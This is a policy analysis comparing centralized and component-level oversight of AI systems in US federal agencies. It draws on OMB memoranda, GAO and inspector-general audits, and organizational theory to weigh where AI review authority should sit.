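# Centralized versus federated oversight of AI inside large bureaucracies

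## How AI oversight is organized inside a large agency

Overseeing artificial intelligence inside an organization means finding out which AI systems its staff use, judging which of them could hurt people, testing those, and repairing or withdrawing the ones that fail. One person can do this at a small firm, but a large bureaucracy has to divide the work, which it can do in two basic ways. Under centralized oversight, one office sets the AI rules for the whole organization and reviews systems itself, sometimes with the power to block them. Under federated oversight, the operating divisions review and approve their own systems, usually under common rules from the top. Most large organizations mix the two. Any mix should be judged by whether it catches unsafe deployments before they do harm, or soon after. An unsafe deployment is an AI system put into real use without the checks its risks require,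 or with faults that can cause serious harm.

The US federal government has an unusually full public record for comparing these arrangements. It writes down its rules, employs auditors to look for failures, and requires most agencies to publish lists of their AI uses. Those lists had 3,611 entries for 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*.

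### One department and its components

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2002 from 22 existing agencies, and its operating divisions, called components, still do very different work. Immigration and Customs Enforcement arrests and deports people, the Transportation Security Administration screens airline passengers, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency pays out disaster aid. Each has its own staff, contractors and technology. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Langevin (2026) describes DHS as one of the government's highest-risk users of AI because its systems are used in border management, transportation safety and law enforcement.

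Suppose one component wants software that compares travelers' faces with a database of photographs. The component's program office picks the vendor, knows how officers will use the tool at a crowded checkpoint, and will be the first to hear about its errors. Its managers also want the tool, because they are responsible for wait times. The component may have its own lawyers, privacy staff and security engineers who can object, but they often work for the same component head.

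The central AI office is at headquarters, and in federal agencies a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) leads it. The office can write one set of rules for every component, notice when two components have bought the same faulty product, and employ specialists whom no single component could keep busy. But it relies on others to tell it which AI tools exist, so it cannot review the face-matching tool if nobody reports it. It can block the tool only if the head of the department has given it that power.

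Auditors work outside this chain of command. An agency's inspector general (IG) is an independent auditor and investigator who reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Some IGs cover a single component, as the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration does for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In September 2026, it found that the IRS inconsistently tracked how it evaluates data quality checks for its riskiest AI models, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026).

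The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress and can compare agencies with one another. In one audit, GAO checked the AI lists of 23 civilian agencies against federal requirements and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that writes the AI rules for the others. *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (GAO, 2026) found that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that a panel of experts had identified. GAO and inspectors general publish findings and recommendations, mostly about systems already in use, but they cannot switch a system off, and management decides how to respond.

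### Where the reviewer sits and whom the reviewer answers to

Arguments about centralized and federated oversight often mix up two separate questions. The first is whether the reviewer works in the central office or in the component. The second is how independent the reviewer's job, budget and reporting line are from the people who want the system deployed.

A central reviewer may not be independent. In the main federal rulebook, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), OMB tells each agency to name a chief AI officer (CAIO) to "champion their agency's AI goals" and makes the same officer responsible for overseeing compliance with the risk rules. If the head of a department judges the CAIO mainly by how many AI tools the department adopts, the CAIO is under pressure to approve them. OMB also lets an agency give the title to an existing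 official, such as its chief information officer, who may then review systems built by their own staff. Langevin reports that arrangements vary widely. Some CAIOs are career officials with dedicated staff, while others hold the post in an acting capacity or combine it with unrelated duties.

A local reviewer can be fairly independent. A testing unit inside a component could report to the component's head instead of the program manager and have funding that the program manager cannot cut. The inspector general's office has more protection from the department's management than any other reviewer inside the department, but it usually gets involved after deployment.

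When an audit shows a central office catching a bad system, the office may have succeeded because it can see every component from headquarters. It may equally have succeeded because of its distance from the program, which a well-protected reviewer inside the component would also have. A department that needs a wider view should move work to the center, but even moving all of it there could achieve nothing if the problem is that reviewers are afraid of their managers.

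### Four steps to catching an unsafe system

Catching an unsafe deployment takes four steps, and a failure at any one of them leaves the system running.

1. Someone with responsibility for oversight learns that the system exists.
2. Someone rates it as risky enough to need special checks.
3. Someone checks it properly.
4. Someone stops it or repairs it.

Oversight of the face-matching tool could fail at each point. A vendor might add face matching through a routine update to software the component already owns, so nobody files a form. The component might list the tool but describe it as only an aid to the officer's judgment, which keeps it out of the high-risk category. It might test the tool on clear passport photographs, though the checkpoint cameras produce blurred ones. Even if good tests show too many false matches, nobody with the authority to withdraw the tool might want to do so during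 the holiday season.

The steps require different strengths. Finding out that a system exists requires reach across the organization. Rating it requires knowledge of how staff will actually use it and some willingness to apply an unwelcome label. Checking it requires technical skill and time, and stopping it requires authority. There is no reason to expect one office to be best at all four, so the right office to oversee AI may differ from step to step.

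### From the 2020 order to the 2025 memorandum

Federal rules first required agencies to list their AI uses in what is called the AI use-case inventory. President Trump created the requirement in Executive Order 13960, which he signed on December 3, 2020. Congress wrote it into law in the Advancing American AI Act, which passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defense bill. FAS traces the inventory's growth since the order. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI and agencies to publish plans for following it.

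OMB issued the first such memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, on March 28, 2024, under President Biden. It drew on both statutes and on Biden's executive order on AI. In addition to listing their systems, agencies now had to put the risky ones through a set of minimum practices before using them. In August, OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) gave instructions for that year's inventory.

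The next administration kept the structure and loosened it. Trump signed a new order on AI in January 2025, and on April 3 OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer gave the reason in a statement that the White House (2025) published: agencies were falling behind in adopting AI, largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes." Langevin compares the two memoranda practice by practice, and the differences that bear most on who does the overseeing, and on what, are these:

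| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that need extra checks | Two classes, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One class, "high-impact" |
| Independent review | By the CAIO or an agency advisory board | By anyone in the agency who took no part in developing the system |
| Monitoring after launch | Continuous, with regular re-evaluation of risk | Reassessment on a schedule that the agency sets |
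| Notice to the public | Plain-language notice | Encouragement to consult users and the public |
| Redress | Human consideration, remedies and a way to opt out | Remedies or appeals |
| Pilots | No separate pilot program | Exempt under conditions |

The change in monitoring is smaller than it looks in the table. M-25-21 still calls for ongoing monitoring that can detect changes in a system or its surroundings, though OMB lets agencies set the frequency. The change in independent review is more important. In 2024, OMB required independent review to be done centrally, by the CAIO or a board. In 2025, it kept a weaker independence requirement but no longer required the review to be central.

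Congress had put the inventory into statute, so OMB could change its form but could not drop it. OMB wrote the list of minimum practices itself, so a later director can rewrite it, as Russell Vought did in 2025.

### What M-25-21 requires

The memorandum gave each agency 60 days to name or keep a CAIO. In the large agencies that fall under the Chief Financial Officers Act (the cabinet departments and some others, such as the Small Business Administration), the CAIO must hold senior executive rank. In every agency, the CAIO must be senior enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary or an equivalent. Large agencies also had 90 days, until early July 2025, to convene an AI governance board. The deputy secretary chairs the board, the CAIO is vice-chair, and the members must include the offices for cybersecurity, budget, law, privacy and civil rights. OMB made the requirement easier to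 meet by letting agencies use an existing body, but in September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general was still telling the agency that it needed a board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

The first of the four steps is the inventory, which the CAIO maintains and the agency updates at least once a year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) covers AI that is in development, in pilots, fully deployed or recently retired, whether the agency built it or bought it, and tells staff to include a system when they are unsure. Agencies may report twenty common office uses, such as transcribing meetings or drafting documents, once for the whole agency, unless a particular use is high-impact. Each individual entry names the agency component. Agencies may withhold an entry from the public version where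 the law allows, but not to avoid embarrassment. OMB asks about testing, impact assessment and independent review only for high-impact systems in full deployment, so a pilot's entry need not show whether anyone has checked the system.

The agency next rates each use of AI. A use is high-impact, with or without human oversight, when the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. OMB lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, among them biometric identification in law enforcement, medical diagnosis, decisions on benefits, and screening of job applicants. An agency official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the CAIO why a given use falls short of the definition, and the CAIO can reverse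 that judgment at any time. The agency chooses which official makes the first judgment, and that official may well work in the component. The CAIO's power to reverse it is useful only if the CAIO reads the explanations skeptically.

The words "principal basis" matter because a component can say that its tool only informs a human decision. Other agencies influence how far components can take that argument. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised in August 2026 that AI that supports applicant evaluation, or quality control before a job offer, likely falls outside the high-impact category. Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

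The third step is checking, in which the agency must apply seven minimum practices to high-impact systems. It tests the system before deployment, writes an AI impact assessment, monitors performance, trains the operators, and arranges human oversight suited to the use. It offers affected people human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, and takes feedback from users and the public. If the agency cannot see a vendor's code or data, it must test the system from outside, for example by querying the service and studying the answers.

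An independent reviewer joins at the impact assessment. OMB requires only that the reviewer work within the agency and not have been involved in development, so the reviewer may work for the same manager as the developers. The reviewer sends comments to the official who signs to accept the risk, but cannot veto the decision. OMB wants an official at the "lowest appropriate level" to sign, and encourages agencies to pick someone accountable for the mission outcome of the system. That person will know the work well, but usually also has the most to gain from approving the system.

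Agencies can add stricter oversight to this minimum, and some have. Langevin found that the General Services Administration, which runs shared technology and purchasing for the government, has a dedicated AI safety team that reviews possible high-impact uses. The Department of Labor has an assessment form that assigns each use a risk category. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small justice agency with few resources, was still working out its procedures. Agencies under the same memorandum thus have quite different degrees of central control. Federal IT systems also need an authorization to operate (ATO), a formal security sign-off, but OMB keeps that process separate, and an ATO does not replace the AI checks.

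In the fourth step, agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document the minimum practices for their high-impact systems, and they must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply. A written waiver can excuse a system from one or more practices. Only the CAIO can grant one, and the CAIO may not delegate the power. The CAIO must first find, based on a risk assessment of that specific system, that following the practice would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The CAIO reports each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency publishes a summary. Each waiver must be recertified every year.

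OMB was much less precise about who ends the use of a system that has neither complied nor received a waiver. It makes "agencies and their CAIOs" responsible and adds that CAIOs must have the authority their duties require, but it does not name the official who gives the order or explain what happens when a component refuses. M-25-21 requires a CAIO's signature when a component asks to skip a practice, but does not require the CAIO to approve a system when the component reports that it has followed every practice. An agency that wants central approval of ordinary high-impact systems has to add that requirement itself.

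### What the rules leave out

M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that broadly covers intelligence, military command, weapons and classified work. Other policies govern those systems, including the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 pushed national security agencies to adopt AI faster (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices and do not file inventories. The Defense Department does not have to inventory individual uses, but it must follow the minimum practices outside its national security systems. Basic and applied research is also exempt, unless its purpose is to develop an application for the agency.

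The pilot exemption is the one most likely to matter inside a civilian department. A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration, if the CAIO certifies it and tracks it centrally, and if people can opt in or out when possible. The agency must still apply the practices "where practicable". OMB set no maximum size or length for pilots, so a component could lawfully use an untested system with members of the public for some time, based on a CAIO's certification.

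### The rules in force in December 2026

There is no sign that OMB has amended or replaced M-25-21. OMB's list of its memoranda, which runs to June 24, 2026, includes M-25-21 and no successor, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) still described it as the memorandum that replaced the earlier policy. The later guidance from the personnel office and the September findings of the inspectors general also use the high-impact category, which is consistent with M-25-21 remaining in force.

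Two newer OMB memoranda make small additions to it. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, requires agencies to look for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" when they buy large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. The second, a March 2026 memorandum, covers information technology in general. It directs the chief information officers of most large agencies to monitor IT programs, advise the agency head on whether to continue, modify or terminate them, and report to OMB monthly from May 2026, as Mondaq's *OMB Issues New Policy on Federal IT Transparency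 and Acquisition Oversight* explains. This gives headquarters another way to see what AI the agency's components are running, at least when the AI belongs to a program large enough to track.

The most recent public instructions for the inventory are for 2025. Instructions for 2026 may already be circulating inside the government, because OMB shared the 2025 guidance there before the public saw it. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* drew on an internal copy of that guidance dated June 27.

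## The case for a central AI office

M-25-21 lets each agency decide whether someone at headquarters must approve an ordinary high-impact system. Supporters of requiring that approval argue that a headquarters office can offer a wider view, common rules and pooled specialists. They add that a reviewer outside the program has less to lose by saying no, and that Congress knows which official has to explain what happened when a system hurts someone.

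Auditors mostly press the points about visibility and expertise, while members of Congress talk more about consistency and a responsible official.

### Seeing every system

One purchase can put the same AI model into several components of a department. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes an order through which DHS licensed facial matching software for use across the department, including identity checks at airports. If one component found that such software failed too often in poor light, its staff could adjust their own procedures and would have no particular reason to tell anyone else. A central office that knew who used the license could warn the other components and press the vendor for a fix.

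Vendors also add AI that nobody ordered. When the General Services Administration acquired software for tracking building maintenance, the vendor offered a chatbot with it. A program office that thinks it is buying a maintenance tool may never report the chatbot.

Headquarters can detect AI use without relying on reports. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration advised the IRS's chief information officer, who is the central authority for the agency's divisions, to keep using network traffic logs to spot visits to outside generative AI sites. It also advised restricting access so that staff do not reveal sensitive information. The logs show unreported AI use, though they would probably miss a chatbot inside an approved product.

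Outside groups want central records too. In December 2023, while OMB was drafting what became M-24-10, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties and technology group, asked for submission standards, quality checks and a centralized inventory in *CDT Comments on OMB-2023-0020 Draft Guidance for Agency Use of AI* (2023). It wanted the inventories to include any impact assessment and to show whether an agency had rated a use as affecting safety or rights and whether it had secured a waiver. An agency can accept this part of the argument without giving headquarters a veto, because its components can still make the decisions when headquarters keeps the records.

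### Sharing scarce experts

Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed named limited access to data scientists, software engineers and similar specialists as an obstacle to buying AI. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, staff on a project that helps assess benefit claims said they had struggled to write criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise. A team without that expertise will also have trouble judging later whether the product is safe to keep using.

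GSA's USAi platform is a working example of pooling. It gives agencies access to chat models from several vendors, and GSA staff test leading models and compare their performance over time. Without it, each agency would have to build its own tests or do without them. But officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet. GSA officials also said that high-impact uses need additional testing, so someone still has to test the model on the component's own cases.

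A single group of experts is also easy to eliminate. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* describes the mass dismissals of 2025, when the administration eliminated 18F, a small digital services team inside GSA. Many recent AI hires were easy to dismiss because they were still on probation. Spreading experts among the components would protect them if a department head abolished one office, but not if cuts reached every office at once, as they did in 2025.

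### Thirteen purchases and the lessons nobody recorded

GAO's review is the best recent evidence that agencies are worse off when nobody gathers knowledge in one place. Its auditors studied 13 AI acquisitions at the Defense Department, DHS, GSA and VA, analyzing 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewing the officials involved. None of the four agencies had a policy requiring staff to record what they learned, and none was collecting lessons systematically.

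VA paid for a system called SoKat that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking so it could alert crisis responders. VA retired the system in January 2023, before putting it into production, because the gain over existing tools did not justify the extra cost. Staff documented no lessons, although VA had several other AI projects on suicide prevention that could have used them.

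The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) provides an example more relevant to unsafe deployments. FEMA used a model to estimate building damage from aerial images. Its staff found that the model struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record. FEMA then chose to continue with the vendor for another 12 months, and the Government Accountability Office warned that FEMA staff using the same contract elsewhere in the country might not learn how reliable the system had been. Department of Homeland Security officials said FEMA had retired the system by February 2026.

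Programs can learn without help from headquarters. Officials running Maven, a military system that picks out potential targets in imagery, realized that their early contracts were too vague to hold vendors to their promises and wrote stricter terms into later ones. But officials at all the agencies GAO selected for review said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI.

GAO recommended that four agencies require their officials to collect lessons from buying AI, including good contract clauses, and send them to one repository that GSA manages. In its April 2025 memorandum on AI procurement (M-25-22), OMB had already told agencies to share knowledge there. All four agencies agreed with GAO's recommendations. DHS planned to update its guidance by July 2026, but GAO still listed all four recommendations as open that month.

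GAO's findings support keeping a central record of lessons, which is a much weaker measure than requiring central approval. A small office with no power over purchases could have told the rest of FEMA about the dwellings. GAO chose its 13 cases for variety, so they cannot show how common the problem is. It assessed the policies in force in September 2025, three months before OMB's deadline for updating them, and it did not measure whether agencies that share lessons buy safer systems.

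### Pressure from the program and pressure from the top

A reviewer at headquarters does not work for the program manager, and so has less to lose by delaying a system. M-25-21 applies this reasoning by allowing only the chief AI officer to sign waivers. But headquarters faces its own pressures, which legal scholars have analyzed in more general terms.

*Allocating Power Within Agencies* (Magill and Vermeule, 2011) describes an agency as a collection of political appointees, civil servants, lawyers, scientists and front-line staff who often disagree. Legal rules shift power among these groups, even rules that seem to concern only the relation between agencies and courts. When a rule pushes a decision down the hierarchy, more people make it, so it is harder for the agency to act consistently. Those people are also more likely to be civil servants, who respond less to politics. Moving a decision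 up has the opposite effects. One case the paper discusses, *United States v. Mead*, concerned tariff rulings, of which 46 customs offices issued 10,000 to 15,000 a year. The Supreme Court thought it absurd to treat rulings produced that way as having the force of law.

Magill and Vermeule present these claims as hypotheses. They note that there is very little systematic evidence on such questions, and they take no position on which arrangement is better. Their argument supports the claim that a central office will be more consistent, but it weakens the claim that the office will find it easier to refuse, because officials near the top are more sensitive to political concerns than line staff are. A central AI office is a good way to spread caution or haste, whichever the White House wants. The Chief AI Officers Council, which brings the agencies' CAIOs together, has changed with the White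 House's priorities. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Desouza, 2026) reports that the Biden administration set up the council to coordinate AI governance and that the Trump administration has turned toward faster adoption.

### One standard and one responsible official

Under M-25-21, two components of an agency can buy the same tool and rate it differently, since each may have its own official deciding what counts as high-impact. Sometimes both ratings are right, because OMB's definition applies to how a tool is used, and face matching that unlocks an employee's phone poses a different risk from face matching that picks out a suspect. A central office can apply the same test to both uses and see both results. FAS makes a similar point about the government as a whole, arguing that M-25-21 makes consistent implementation harder by leaving more to each agency.

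Members of Congress have tried to write this into law, without success. The AI LEAD Act would have required every agency to have a chief AI officer, and a Senate committee approved it 10–2 in July 2023, MeriTalk reported. Representatives Gerry Connolly and Andrew Garbarino introduced a House version in June 2024, which FedScoop (2024) described as a way to put the existing requirement into statute. Connolly argued that the government needed dedicated leadership on AI, and Garbarino said consistent oversight would help agencies coordinate, according to ExecutiveGov (2024). The PREPARED for AI Act, which also did not become law, would have set up a risk-based model for how agencies govern, buy and use AI, according to *Senate Report 118-291*.

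The idea returned in April 2026 in the American Leadership in AI Act. One subtitle of the draft released by the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026) reuses the older bill's name, "AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment." According to the text on BillSponsor, each agency would have 45 days to name a CAIO, who should be a full-time employee if practicable. The CAIO would write a procedure for classifying risk, review systems already in use for potential harm, and ensure accountability when flawed or biased decisions affect people. The CAIO's listed duties do not include an express power to block a system. GAO would report on whether the officers were effective. OMB would have to issue a new directive within five years, and the subtitle would lapse 90 days after that.

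Part of the case for putting one official in charge of AI is that responsibility is otherwise hard to trace. *Subdelegating Powers* (2017), a law review article, describes how agency heads pass down much of the power that Congress gives them, which can make it hard to say who decided something. Magill and Vermeule give the example of a general counsel who has sole control of an agency's court cases, and so gets all the credit for winning and all the blame for losing. Colleagues who disagree know that the decision is hers and may argue less vigorously. The sole head of an AI office could therefore hear fewer objections, which would be a real drawback in an office whose job is to find faults.

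Accountability also requires an official with the power to act. Jules Polonetsky, a former chief privacy officer at DoubleClick and AOL, said in Axios' *A chief privacy officer's view of CAIOs* (2024) that without tools, staff and authority such posts "can just be for show." Some state governments add the title to an existing job such as chief information officer, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *State Leadership in Public Sector AI Governance* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025) examined whether 266 federal agencies had met the requirements to name a chief AI officer and publish a compliance plan. According to FedScoop, it found that limited transparency, scarce resources and inconsistent compliance still hindered governance. Officers also leave, so the person who approved a system may be gone by the time it fails. Brookings' *Where do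 chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026) studies 27 former officers, only two and a half years after OMB first required agencies to have them.

### Objections and replies

Critics expect a central office to become a bottleneck. Senior VA leaders told GAO that contracts under the standard purchasing rules can already take two years to award, and another approval would add to that. Components might also avoid review by calling their AI something else. Supporters usually reply that headquarters should review only the riskiest systems and write rules for the rest. Magill and Vermeule explain why such rules can make delegation safer. Under the *Accardi* principle, courts hold an agency to its own rules, so a senior official who has issued a rule can delegate decisions with less fear of losing control. Many internal AI decisions will never reach a judge, though, so headquarters would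 have to check a sample of them itself.

Headquarters also has less direct knowledge of how a tool performs. FEMA's own staff noticed the trouble with dwellings, and an office in Washington reading the vendor's documents probably would not have. Courts have faced the same difficulty with agency hearings, in which one official hears the witnesses and a superior can overrule the result. The Supreme Court first held that "the one who decides must hear," then relaxed this to require only that the superior become familiar with the case. In *Universal Camera* (1951), it held that judges should still give weight to the findings of the examiner who saw the witnesses, so a superior who rejects those findings needs a good explanation. A central AI office could work the same way, provided the component writes up how the tool performs and headquarters gives reasons whenever it disagrees.

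Another worry is that a central mistake affects every component. FEMA's purchase of generative AI for drafting disaster-preparedness plans shows how this could happen. To meet its deadlines, FEMA used an existing contract that limited the AI terms it could add, and it could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. Any buyer relying on the same terms would have had the same gap. Defenders of central review can answer that one shared mistake is easier to notice than ten separate ones and needs only one correction. This is a good answer as long as components keep testing for themselves. If they take headquarters' approval as proof that a tool is safe, the mistake may last longer than a local one would.

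The hardest objection to answer is that the central office may have to both promote AI and police it. Axios (2024) described CAIOs under Biden as responsible for both, so the dual role predates M-25-21. At VA, a central team promoted the AI chat tools it should have been checking. Supporters can reply that a promoter hears about new systems early, because program staff seek out people who offer tools and money and avoid people who can only refuse. That helps the office find systems, but does not make it more willing to stop them.

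Magill and Vermeule describe how the law protects administrative law judges, who hear disputes inside agencies. It keeps them apart from investigators, another agency sets their pay, and their own agency can remove them only after a formal hearing. A department could give its AI reviewers a milder version of this protection, with a budget and a supervisor separate from the adoption effort, much as large banks separate the staff who validate models from those who build them. The American Leadership in AI Act would instead make one officer responsible for both promoting AI and reviewing it for harm.

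## The case for control by the components

FEMA's own staff found the flaw in its damage model. Supporters of component control think such cases are typical, because the harm an AI system does depends on circumstances that only the operating unit knows. They also argue that many components already run safety systems that can accommodate AI, and that the law often gives the component the decision. Finally, they claim that officials take more care when they answer for results, and that staff who wait too long for headquarters will turn to unapproved tools.

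### Knowledge that is hard to send upstairs

The argument about knowledge is the strongest of these, and it is much older than AI. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argued against the central planning of whole economies. Hayek granted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which cargo ship is sailing half empty this week. Planners cannot collect it as statistics, because statistics must lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. Hayek therefore wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot."

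An AI inventory loses information in the same way. An entry can record that a component matches faces at checkpoints and that someone tested the software, but it will not record that the afternoon sun blinds the camera at one gate, or that officers on a short-staffed shift accept every match. Such details matter under OMB's M-25-21, which counts a change in the context of use as a "significant modification" if it makes earlier tests misleading. The component will usually know about that change first.

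Hayek also said that the man on the spot needs information from outside, which prices supply in a market. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economize without knowing why. A government department has no such signal for risk, so by Hayek's reasoning, headquarters would still need to pass on warnings even if components made the decisions.

In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (1992), Jensen and Meckling applied the idea inside firms. They call knowledge "specific" when it is hard to transfer and "general" when it is easy to transfer. An organization can either move the knowledge to the person who decides, as when a component writes up its tool's performance for headquarters, or move the decision to the person who knows.

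The write-up takes more work than it seems to. In hindsight, one sentence about dwellings would have warned the rest of FEMA. But nobody knows in advance which detail will be critical, so the component would have to send many details, most of them useless, and headquarters would have to absorb them. This is a good argument against relying on longer forms to fill the gaps in a central office's knowledge.

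Moving a decision down also has a cost, because subordinates have aims of their own. Let *d* be the number of levels between the head of the organization and the person who decides. Jensen and Meckling add the cost of poor information, *I(d)*, to the cost of conflicting aims, *A(d)*. The first falls as the decision moves toward the people with the relevant knowledge, while the second keeps rising. The total is lowest where one more step down would save exactly as much on information as it would add in conflict, or −*I′(d)* = *A′(d)*. At the level with the best knowledge, *I* has stopped falling and *A* is still rising, so the theory, which supporters of component control like to cite, places the decision somewhat above that level.

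Headquarters also has specific knowledge. Jensen and Meckling count scientific knowledge as specific because it is hard to pass on. A headquarters specialist's knowledge of how face matching fails is as hard to send down as the checkpoint officer's knowledge is to send up. A safe decision needs both, and they describe combining the specific knowledge of widely separated people as particularly challenging.

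### A veto that nobody can use

Giving headquarters the final say may change little, as Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows much less than a subordinate will usually approve whatever the subordinate proposes, provided their aims are not too far apart, because she might pick something worse on her own. A boss with too many decisions to make approves many projects she would have rejected if she'd had time to learn about them. A central AI office with many systems to oversee and a small staff is in this position.

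Their model also shows how a veto can discourage the subordinate from learning. The boss finds out which project is best for her with probability *E*. The subordinate gains *b* if his favorite project goes ahead, and only a fraction *β* of that if the boss's favorite does. When the boss can overrule him, his knowledge counts only if she is uninformed, so raising his chance of being informed is worth (1 − *E*)*b* per unit to him. When he has the final say, it is worth (1 − *βE*)*b*, which is at least as much. If *E* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, these values are 0.4*b* and 0.7*b*, so a component would have nearly twice as much reason to study its own tool if headquarters could not overrule it.

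A subordinate studies projects to find the one he likes best. If a component mostly wants shorter lines, any extra effort it makes may go into finding faster software, and the department could gain little in safety. How much the department gains depends on how closely its aims match the component's.

Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from his boss's may tell her less if she has formal authority, since she could use what she learns to overrule him. If their aims are close, her authority may encourage him to tell her more. A department that adds a central veto could thus end up with a worse list of its AI systems, especially in the components where it most needs a good one.

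### Existing safety systems and existing law

A hospital that adopts software to find lung nodules already has radiologists who read the scans and managers who look into missed diagnoses. NASA has its own flight-safety rules. Supporters of component control would have existing staff oversee AI as part of their current work, instead of making them explain medicine or spaceflight to a new office. OMB partly agrees. It tells agencies to use existing processes for AI governance wherever possible, and lets them extend an existing appeals process to decisions made with AI.

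This argument is good for medicine and aviation. It is weaker for a loan program, which may hear appeals but has no routine comparable to a plane crash investigation. The existing process also has to work in practice. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) has required an authorization to operate for its IT systems since 2014, but the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) found that 73 of the department's 82 operational AI uses had started without one. The inspector general faulted the department's central IT office, so the case isn't evidence against component control, but it shows that a department can fail to apply an old rule to new technology even when nobody disputes that the rule applies.

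The legal argument varies even more between departments. Congress made the head of the Federal Aviation Administration, a component of the Department of Transportation, the final authority on acquiring and operating that agency's equipment, including the air traffic control system. At DHS, the law generally vests the components' functions in the secretary, who can delegate them or take them back. M-25-21 leaves officials' existing legal powers alone, so a chief AI officer cannot use the memorandum to take over a decision that Congress gave to someone else. Requiring central approval for such a decision would take a new law, but that doesn't show that the component is better at catching unsafe systems.

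### Answering for results

OMB prefers that the official accountable for a program's results also accept the risk of its AI, on the idea that people take more care when a failure will be their own. Jensen and Meckling's account of ownership explains when this works. An owner who ruins a machine loses money, because the machine will sell for less. An employee cannot sell the machine, so the employer has to create the incentive by measuring performance and rewarding or punishing it. Staff soon notice when the rewarded goal differs from the official one.

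Accountability for the mission makes people careful about whatever the agency measures, so it adds little extra safety at an agency that doesn't measure errors. A checkpoint manager judged on wait times will take great care over wait times, but she will give false matches the same attention only if someone counts them and holds them against her. She isn't harmed by a false match, just as an immigration officer isn't harmed when Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app, misidentifies someone.

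### Queues and unapproved tools

Hale (2026), in *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools*, reported that two-thirds of workers use AI that their employers have not approved, and that some of them share sensitive business and customer information with public AI tools. Supporters of component control blame slow central approval. They argue that a unit that can approve a tool in a week keeps its staff on tools it can monitor.

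There is little evidence that approval queues push staff toward unapproved AI tools. According to Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026), workers are turning to outside tools as employers' training and oversight fail to keep pace, which sounds more like too little guidance than too much review. The USDA Office of Inspector General traced unapproved AI mainly to poor inventory controls. Queues do exist. Natalie Buda Smith, who directs digital strategy at the Library of Congress, said in October 2026 that staff there often propose more AI experiments than her team can support. Showing that queues lead to unapproved use would require comparing staff who waited a long time for approval with staff who did not.

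### What the 2025 policy took from this view

The White House has adopted much of the components' position. Its fact sheet *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, issued with OMB memorandum M-25-21, recast chief AI officers (CAIOs) as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy." The White House promised that accountability for AI would mirror the existing process for government IT, with no new layers of approval. CAIOs would promote lower-risk AI and mitigate the risks of higher-impact AI. In the memorandum, OMB told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and to let agency heads delegate the acceptance of risk to officials throughout the agency.

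The stated reasons for control by the components are mostly speed and cost. M-25-21 mentions local knowledge only in a footnote, where OMB encourages agencies to keep their own AI guidelines because guidance has to fit its context. An administration that wanted decisions made close to the facts would presumably not have weakened the rule on independent review, since someone close to the facts has to be free to act on bad news.

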